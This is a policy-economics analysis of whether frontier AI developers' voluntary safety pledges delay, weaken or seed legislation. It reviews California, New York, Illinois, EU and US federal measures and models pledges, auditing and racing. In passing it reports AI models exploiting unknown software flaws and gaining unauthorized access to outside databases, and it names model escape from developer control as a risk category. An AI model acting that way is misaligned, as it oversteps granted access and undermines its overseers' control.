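*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions developers' pledges, though the governor would probably have cited them there if they had persuaded him that a law was unnecessary. His main objection was that the bill covered models according to their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses.

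Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and the consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable." The other work he cited as a reason for patience was government work: guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, state agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure, and more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous month.

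Governor Newsom's veto message contains the reasons he was willing to give in public. He opened it by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he may have worried about losing them. The companies' pledges may also have made the veto easier to defend, but the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, was the one who brought them up. Wiener called the pledges admirable and said after the veto that no one could enforce them.

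### SB 53 and the duty to publish

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting report, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), was published that June. It set out an approach it called "trust but verify," in which companies would design their own safety practices and the government would check their claims. According to PYMNTS's summary, the group's principles included disclosure of risks, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and outside checks on companies' assessments of their own models.

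According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), bills in several states turned from liability for harm toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Newsom signed California's new bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

In SB 53, California's legislature cited existing pledges as a reason to do more. It acknowledged that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting has to be mandatory.

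Brookings concludes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, which puts them on an equal footing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because mandatory disclosure holds developers to their safety commitments while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

SB 53 also added duties that companies had not taken on. The July 2025 draft would have required them to assess the risks of models they used only internally and publish the results. The Carnegie Endowment observed at the time that no major developer was doing this. The final law kept the assessment requirement, but developers send summaries to the state's emergency services office instead of publishing the results.

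One company, OpenAI, did directly ask California for a lighter rule in exchange for voluntary action. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom proposing that the state treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 as enacted still applies to companies that have signed such agreements.

The law's reliance on company frameworks is a weakness. A large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, but it writes that framework and may revise it, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did nothing to prevent this. A company that expects the state to enforce its promises also has a reason to promise less, much like a firm facing the ratchet effect. But if Anthropic was worried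 about competitors, as Semafor reported, SB 53 does not explain this change.

Supporters of SB 53 present it as a first step. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others (2026), argues that the law will produce evidence about AI risks that later laws can build on. The writers want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They know the field well, but one of them now works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

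Another California bill, SB 813, would have openly rewarded voluntary action, as the EPA's Performance Track program did. The version introduced in 2025 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. The public would have given up part of its right to sue, and whether it got enough in return would have depended on how well the certifiers did their job.

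### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to PYMNTS, IBM and Meta opposed the bill, arguing that small developers could not afford to comply. Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote it, replied that the bill covered only companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models.

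Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought it close to SB 53 and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which made the final rule laxer than the one legislators had passed. Hochul publicly justified the changes by saying that New York and California should share one standard. If pledges contributed to the weakening, they did so indirectly, because the California law she used as a model was based on what companies were already doing.

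Illinois went beyond existing practice with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules, also describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

| Law | What leading developers already did or had promised | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, both sent to the state |
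| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Incident reports to the state, from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety framework | An independent audit every year, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test for serious risks and reduce them | A legal duty to do so |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus in these laws and in bills from other states, such as Michigan, all of which focus on having developers publish and follow safety frameworks. This agreement is easier to explain if legislators started from documents that companies had already written, but states may also have copied each other, as New York copied California.

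In Europe, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, late in the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead. Here, governments did offer self-regulation as a reason to regulate less. The European Parliament resisted, and the final Act imposes legal duties on the models' developers.

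The EU then published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the code gives developers detailed guidance on how to meet their duties under the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has those duties and must show in another way that it meets them. Companies that decline an American pledge have no such duties.

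Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, which receive little attention in the Act itself. They also worry that the Act leaves developers wide discretion and that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the rules. A company can therefore influence a binding law by helping to write the code that interprets it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

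According to CSIS, the US federal government opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it feared that too many rules would slow development. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reported the next day in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

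Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
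3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord is much more specific than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company is responsible, but less specific about what counts as safe. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to examine. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as instructions for the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

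The accord's signatories wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they would carry out the controls whether or not anyone required them to. The wording about codifying the steps resembles that of 2023. But the signatories raised law only as a possibility, whereas the Biden administration announced an executive order and a plan to seek legislation on the same day as the 2023 pledges.

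Deadlines followed in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders can check the companies against these dates, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

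### Companies that ask for a law

Some developers have gone beyond pledges and asked for binding rules. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation in June and has since given members of Congress a draft bill.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of certain kinds would have 72 hours to report it. Much of the bill's wording comes from California's laws and began partly as company practice.

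The draft would make outside review compulsory for the companies it covers, which a pledge cannot do, but it would also limit governments' powers. The Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable risk of disaster in the near future, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Asking for a new law can therefore mean asking for less regulation overall, depending on which laws it would replace.

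### Congress after the accord

If the accord was meant to keep a law off the agenda, it did not work for long. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. On November 18, California's government published recommendations for further safety legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

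*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power over developers |
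|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | No release without government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for developers, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

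These bills go well beyond the accord, which lets a company pick its own auditor. The SAFE AI Act would put government staff inside the company to test models even before it uses them internally. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already handles new models.

None of these proposals has passed. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. Most of its measures would not apply until 18 months after it became law. The accord may affect the outcome if opponents argue that lawmakers should first give the companies' new auditors time to prove themselves. December's deadlines make that argument more plausible than it was in September.

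### Pledges as delay and pledges as drafts

The argument that pledges delay legislation is based mainly on the federal record. In 2023 companies promised to keep their commitments until there was regulation, and more than three years later Congress has not passed a law on the same issues. The administration's main response to the incidents of 2026 was another set of promises. Companies benefit from this delay even if none of them planned it. Coggins and colleagues mention that developers may have shaped the Seoul commitments partly to avoid outside regulation, but they do not test this.

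The states provide the best evidence that legislators used pledges as a basis for law. California's legislature described voluntary frameworks as good practice and made them compulsory because some developers were falling short. Legislators could use existing frameworks to define what a responsible developer does. The frameworks also made it harder for companies to argue that publishing one was impossible or too expensive.

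A pledge may help pass a law that requires what companies already do and, at the same time, make a stricter law look unnecessary. The survey experiments on voters and officials also suggest this. California's record fits this pattern. SB 53 is a clear gain over having no law, but it requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. New York dropped its ban on risky releases and kept the duty to publish. Yet Illinois added audits, and the proposals in Congress are stricter than anything companies have promised, so existing practice has not set a firm upper limit on regulation.

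Timing alone doesn't show what caused what. The Biden administration was already drafting its executive order when the companies made their pledges in July 2023, so it would probably have issued the order without them. Companies also tend to make pledges when they expect a law, which alone could explain why pledges and laws appear close together. By December 2026 Congress was responding to several things besides the accord. Voters had just changed its majority, and over the previous year AI models had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, as Ziosi and colleagues describe.

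Rules can also become laxer for reasons unrelated to pledges. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as part of a program to simplify its rules. If companies had made pledges a month before the postponement, the delay would have looked like a result of those pledges.

Following individual provisions through a bill's successive drafts would give better evidence. If pledges weaken laws, legislators should be quicker to drop a duty after companies promise something similar, and they should cite the promise as a reason somewhere in the record of the negotiations. OpenAI made that argument in its letter to Newsom. No official accepts it in the governor's veto message or in the findings of SB 53.

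## Which models fit frontier AI pledges

Most economic models of early action are based on something like a factory that installs a filter. The filter is expensive to remove, an inspector can find it, and it costs about the same whether or not rival factories install one. A frontier developer's promise to test its AI models, or to stop work on a dangerous one, may have none of these properties. Some, but not all, of the earlier results depend on these properties.

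### A pledge that may not be kept

Developers can't undo some voluntary steps, such as publishing a safety method or running a test, but they can withdraw a promise about future models. Anthropic did not consult affected parties, safety researchers or governments when it dropped its promise to pause, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

In the example, a cut of *q* is worth 2*q* to the public and costs the firm *q*². Without bargaining, an irreversible early cut of 0.355 lowered the chance of a law from 0.50 to 0.21 and raised welfare from 0.25 to 0.63. Suppose the firm only pledges this cut and keeps its word with probability *s*. If a law passes, the firm has to cut 1 whether or not it kept the pledge. If no law passes, welfare is 0.584 when the firm keeps the pledge and 0 when it doesn't, so expected welfare is 0.584*s*.

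A regulator that knows *s* therefore gains 1 − 0.584*s* from a law. The chance of a law is again half of this gain, so *p* = (1 − 0.584*s*)/2. A regulator that takes every pledge at face value acts as if *s* were 1, so the chance of a law is 0.21 whatever the true value of *s*.

| Chance that the firm keeps its pledge | Chance of a law if the regulator knows this | Welfare if the regulator knows this | Welfare if it takes the pledge at face value | Expected cut if it takes the pledge at face value |
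|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

With no pledge, welfare is 0.25 and the expected cut is 0.50. A trusting regulator therefore does worse than with no pledge only if *s* is below about 0.18. Above that, much of the welfare gain comes from effort the regulator saves. With a trusting regulator, the expected cut is always smaller than with no pledge, by almost a third at even odds. For a risk that could kill many people, the size of the cut probably matters more than the regulator's workload. A regulator that knows *s* keeps the expected cut between 0.47 and 0.50 whatever *s* is.

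The regulator's judgment also affects whether the firm wants to be reliable. If the regulator knows *s*, the firm's expected cost is 0.50 when it never keeps its word and 0.31 when it always does, so it would gain from making its pledge binding. If the regulator is trusting, the firm's expected cost is 0.31 when it keeps its word and 0.21 when it doesn't.

The example treats *s* as a fixed number, but developers are most tempted to break a promise when they have the most to lose by keeping it. A good record in easy cases is therefore weak evidence that a developer will keep its promises in hard ones. If a company tests nine ordinary models as promised but skips the tests for the tenth, which is the only dangerous one, it has kept 90 percent of its promises without preventing any of the harm.

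A revocable pledge can therefore still forestall a law by making it less likely to pass. But the proof that welfare must rise when this happens no longer holds, because it assumed that the early cut would remain in place if no law passed.

### What outsiders can check

Officials can read a company's safety framework, but they depend on the company for most of what they would need to estimate *s*, such as whether it ran its tests properly and what its unreleased models can do. They may also struggle to interpret the information they get. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a description of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise," caused partly by uncompetitive pay.

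Technical checks could replace some of this trust. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models once they are in use. For fifteen of them, a major provider already runs the necessary technology commercially. But this readiness depends on the company's cooperation. A company could, for example, lie about which model it is running, so the tools are less useful for companies that officials have reason to distrust. The ratings are also one researcher's judgment, although a second rater checked seven and gave the same rating for five.

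Ansari also points out that rules such as the EU AI Act identify risky models by the computing power used to train them. A developer can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to other software. A regulator that sees only the training run may miss the danger, even if the company reports everything the rule requires.

An outside evaluator helps only if the company can't choose a favorable verdict. Suppose an auditor would spot a dangerous flaw half the time, and the company must accept the first auditor's report. If it could instead consult three auditors whose mistakes are unrelated and publish only the best report, it would get caught only when all three spot the flaw, or one time in eight. In the earlier example of safe and dangerous firms, the fine needed to deter a false pledge would rise from 6 to 42. The White House accord lets each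 company pick its auditor, so the value of the audit depends largely on whether the company must disclose the auditors it dismissed.

Another difficulty with signaling models is that they assume the firm knows whether it is dangerous, but a developer may not know what its AI model can do until people have used it for months. Its pledge can then reveal how worried or careful the developer is, but not how dangerous the AI model is. A developer that suspects a danger may avoid looking for it, like the firm that skipped a safety audit because the audit would have led to a rule.

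The results on certification apply better to frontier AI pledges. If most leading developers submit to a demanding outside test and one refuses, officials can reasonably suspect that it is dangerous. This inference requires a certificate that a dangerous developer can't get, and existing company evaluations don't provide one.

### Standards that companies write for themselves

No American law on frontier safety is a tax, so the result that a large firm does too much early to lower its tax rate has no obvious counterpart in AI. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes something like a tax, but developers would join voluntarily, and the scheme would pay for itself out of the profits of the race. It is meant for a world with no central authority, so no regulator would set a rate that a developer could influence.

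Liability comes closest to a corrective tax. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes saves money by preventing harm, and its good behavior doesn't change the liability rules it faces. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $1 billion. It would not spend $3 billion to remove the risk, although society would gain $7 billion if it did. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, lists judgment-proofness among the problems that compulsory insurance might correct.

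The worry with standards is the ratchet effect, which takes an unusual form under California's SB 53 because the law enforces frameworks that companies write themselves. Suppose a safety test costs a company 3 and saves it 4 by preventing accidents, and promising the test in public is worth another 1 in reputation. If a legal duty to keep the promise adds 2 in paperwork and legal risk, the company will run the test but delete the promise. The framework then looks weaker even though the company still runs the test, and outsiders lose their means of checking that it does.

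The ratchet should be weaker for costly new safety research, as in Puller's two-firm model. Several developers do their own safety research, so no single developer can keep a standard low by doing nothing.

### How hard it is to pass a law

In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, firms do more to prevent a law as the threat of one grows, until preventing it would cost too much.

The American record is roughly consistent with this. In 2023 a federal law was unlikely, and the White House commitments were vague. In California, the legislature passed a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed. Another became law a year later, despite the companies' frameworks. But the pledges may have been vague for other reasons, such as how little anyone knew in 2023 about testing these models.

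An industry can also make a law harder to pass without reducing any harm. In the 2*q* − *q*² example, suppose lobbying doubles the cost of the regulator's effort, from *p*² to 2*p*².

| | Early cut of 0.355 | Lobbying, no early cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Expected total cut | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Firm's expected cost, before paying for lobbying | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Welfare, before the cost of lobbying | 0.63 | 0.125 |

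The firm prefers lobbying to making a pledge if lobbying costs less than about 0.06. Both make a law less likely by a similar amount, but harm to the public falls only about half as much with lobbying. If the firm lobbied and also made a small pledge, an observer might credit the pledge with stopping the law.

Some AI companies have made arguments that could have this effect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how they have presented themselves as essential to national security in a race against hostile countries, and argues that this framing encourages faster development rather than regulation. But the same companies also asked federal agencies to build up their ability to test powerful models.

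The bargaining models, in which the regulator gives up a law in return for a target, fit less well. The White House accord contains no such exchange, since its signatories raised the possibility of turning it into law. OpenAI came closer in its letter to Governor Newsom, which proposed that California accept other commitments as compliance. A federal law that replaced stricter state laws would be closer still. If Congress negotiated such a law with developers, their existing practices could become the starting point. Fleckinger and Glachant's warning that early action can lower a negotiated target would then apply.

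### Promising to slow down in a race

A developer that delays a release may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the cost of its pledge depends on what its rivals do, unlike the cost of a factory's filter. Anthropic gave this dependence on rivals as its reason for no longer promising to pause unconditionally.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026, an unreviewed preprint) models two developers that each choose when to release a product. The product improves and becomes safer with time, but the first to release gets 70 percent of the market in the numerical example. Earnings are given here as fractions of what a perfect product would earn if it were released today and had the whole market. With no pledges, one developer releases at time 0.38 and the other waits until 2.40, and each earns 0.21. (Qi has both releasing at 0.38, but each would then earn only 0.15, and either could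 earn more by waiting.) If both waited until 2.40, each would earn 0.36.

Qi concludes that credible pledges to wait can therefore hold, but the proof leaves out how the firms choose their pledges. If one firm has bound itself to wait until 2.40, the other can pledge a slightly earlier date, release first and earn 0.50. Both firms know this, so neither wants to commit alone. The problem goes away if each pledge takes effect only when the other firm makes the same one. A firm that refuses then returns to the race and earns 0.21.

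Qi's claim that compulsory waiting periods make products worse has a similar flaw. In the model, a waiting period delays the profits of both the leader and the follower by the same amount, so it gives neither a reason to finish its product earlier.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, build their model around conditional pledges. Two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and move 50 percent faster in the main example. A developer that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. With the paper's settings and a 60 percent risk of disaster, the average payoffs per round are:

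| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

In the model, when the risk is between about 33 and 78 percent, each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both took them. Below that range, the developers earn more if both skip precautions. Above it, they tend to take precautions without any intervention.

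In Han and colleagues' model, developers can agree before the race to be safe, and the agreement counts only if both accept. If one of them breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down. A developer that openly refuses to pledge faces no penalty. They find that this arrangement reduces unsafe development in the range of risk where there is a conflict. At low risk it doesn't reduce unsafe development, whereas punishing every unsafe developer would. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk in advance, but punishment has to be effective, or developers that pledge and then cheat will survive.

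The paper describes low-risk racing as good for society, but its calculations count only the developers' payoffs. If disasters also hurt other people, unsafe development could be harmful well below the 33 percent threshold. The method also differs from games in which firms look ahead. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players who copy successful strategies, whereas frontier AI has a handful of companies that employ lawyers and remember past dealings.

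The order of moves also differs, because the penalty for breaking a pledge is fixed before anyone pledges and no regulator decides afterwards whether to make a further rule. The model therefore can't show whether pledges weaken later laws. It does support a law that enforces pledges, provided the law doesn't let a company escape the penalty by rewriting its promise during the race, as SB 53 does.

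Developers might also slow down without government involvement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. In the kind of equilibrium they mainly study, the firms race when this risk is low, may either race or keep pace with safety research when it is intermediate, and keep pace when it is high.

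The more firms earn by racing, the higher the risk of disaster must be before they prefer to slow down. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so the firms prefer to race forever unless racing brings a risk of disaster above about 5 percent a year. The public would want them to slow down at a much lower risk, because it would bear losses that the firms in this model ignore.

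Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A disclosure law could therefore make voluntary restraint more likely. The models of forestalling leave out this possibility because in them a law replaces voluntary action.

People seem to race even when the stakes are small. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Early choices, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind drove unsafe choices, along with participants' appetite for risk. The result is consistent with Anthropic's explanation, although the participants were not company boards.

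Besides racing each other, frontier developers face the ordinary free-rider problem. Trout notes that one developer's safety research helps the others, and that a serious accident at one would damage the reputation of all. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave safety work to the others. Having only a few frontier developers reduces free-riding, as in the pollution models, but it doesn't remove the fear that a rival will pull ahead.

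### Rules that burden rivals

Companies that ask for a law may want to bind themselves or their competitors. A law that copies what a company already does can leave that company better off, even if it burdens rivals only slightly. *Law Proofing the Future* cites research on dominant firms that turn their internal processes into standards and so disadvantage competitors with different systems. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of government intervention to slow AI fear it would mainly protect incumbents.

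California and New York aimed their laws at large developers, which limits the harm to newcomers. The rivals most likely to lose are other large companies that had published or tested less. Meta's opposition to New York's bill would fit this explanation, but Meta may simply have disliked the bill.

Denicolò's signaling version also requires a leader that complies early to show that compliance is affordable. Developers may have shown this for a duty to publish frameworks by already publishing them, but no leading developer has shown that it can afford to pause.

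The result by Lutz and colleagues, in which a leader keeps its quality down to get a weaker minimum standard, fits frontier AI pledges poorly. In their model, the leader fixes its quality permanently before the regulator acts, but frontier developers replace their AI models so often that a regulator could wait for the next one. The result might still hold for longer-lasting things, such as data center security.

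### When the rule comes first

In some models of AI regulation, the regulator sets a rule first and developers respond. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, say for medical use. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist adds more.

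In the paper's example, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, and adding *x* units costs either company *x*². Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist's product only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
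| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 for the specialist makes the product slightly less safe than no rule would, because the developer knows the specialist must meet it, stops investing and leaves the specialist to pay. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split of revenue in which both companies get a share, some weak minimum reduces safety in this way. With a minimum for each company, safety doubles and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation.

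Whether the rule backfires depends on the order of moves. If the regulator unexpectedly set a minimum of 0.49 after the developer had already invested 0.25, the specialist would still bring safety to 0.50 and the rule would have no effect. If the developer expected that minimum, it would stop investing, just as it would if the rule were already in force.

A regulator with discretion could instead lead the developer to invest more. Suppose the regulator cares only about safety and, after seeing the developer's investment, sets the highest minimum that the specialist can meet without losing money. With revenue still split equally, the developer invests 0.375 and the minimum is 1.125. The developer invests more because its early work lets the regulator demand more from the specialist, and the developer shares the resulting revenue. The specialist only breaks even, so in practice it would probably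 insist on a larger share.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the rule also comes first. Minimum safety requirements for companies that use a provider's model can increase the provider's own safety investment, but under other conditions they may have a negative effect. Both papers are about how duties are divided between companies, and neither includes a pledge. The backfiring result is a warning about laws that regulate only the uses of AI, whereas the new American laws apply mainly to frontier developers.

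*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds few attempts to quantify what proposed AI regulations would do. The pollution models remain the main source of predictions about a regulator that reacts to what a company has already done.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

Several models predict the same broad behavior, such as a company asking for regulation or making a pledge shortly before a law passes, but they differ on the details.

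| Explanation | What would favor it over the others |
|---|---|
| Pledges forestall laws | Sponsors drop a duty after companies promise something similar, and revive it when a company breaks the promise |
| Lobbying forestalls laws | A bill fails after a campaign against it, whether or not companies have pledged anything |
| Ratchet effect | Companies delete promises when a law is about to make them enforceable, even if competition has not changed |
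| Raising rivals' costs | A company supports duties it already meets and opposes those its rivals could meet more cheaply |
| Signaling | Officials change their view of costs or danger after a company passes a test that a dangerous one would fail |
| Race between developers | A company drops a promise when rivals advance, and restores it once they accept the same limit |
| Enforced pledges, as in Han and colleagues | Companies keep promises better where breaking them carries a penalty, and some openly refuse to promise |
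| Weak rules that backfire, as in Laufer and colleagues | General-purpose developers cut safety spending after a rule that binds only the companies adapting their models |

Anthropic's change of policy, for example, fits both the ratchet effect and a race. The company's response to a law that made every developer pause on the same terms would better distinguish the two explanations. It should support such a law, despite the expense of pausing, if competition was the reason for the change, but resist it if the aim was to avoid legal duties.

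The same test helps show why a company is asking for regulation. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs will favor duties that are cheap for itself, while one that wants assurance that its rivals will also hold back should accept even duties that are expensive for itself, provided they bind everyone and somebody checks compliance. Lobbying records and comments on draft bills are better evidence than a company's general statements of support, because they would show which provisions it tried to add or remove.
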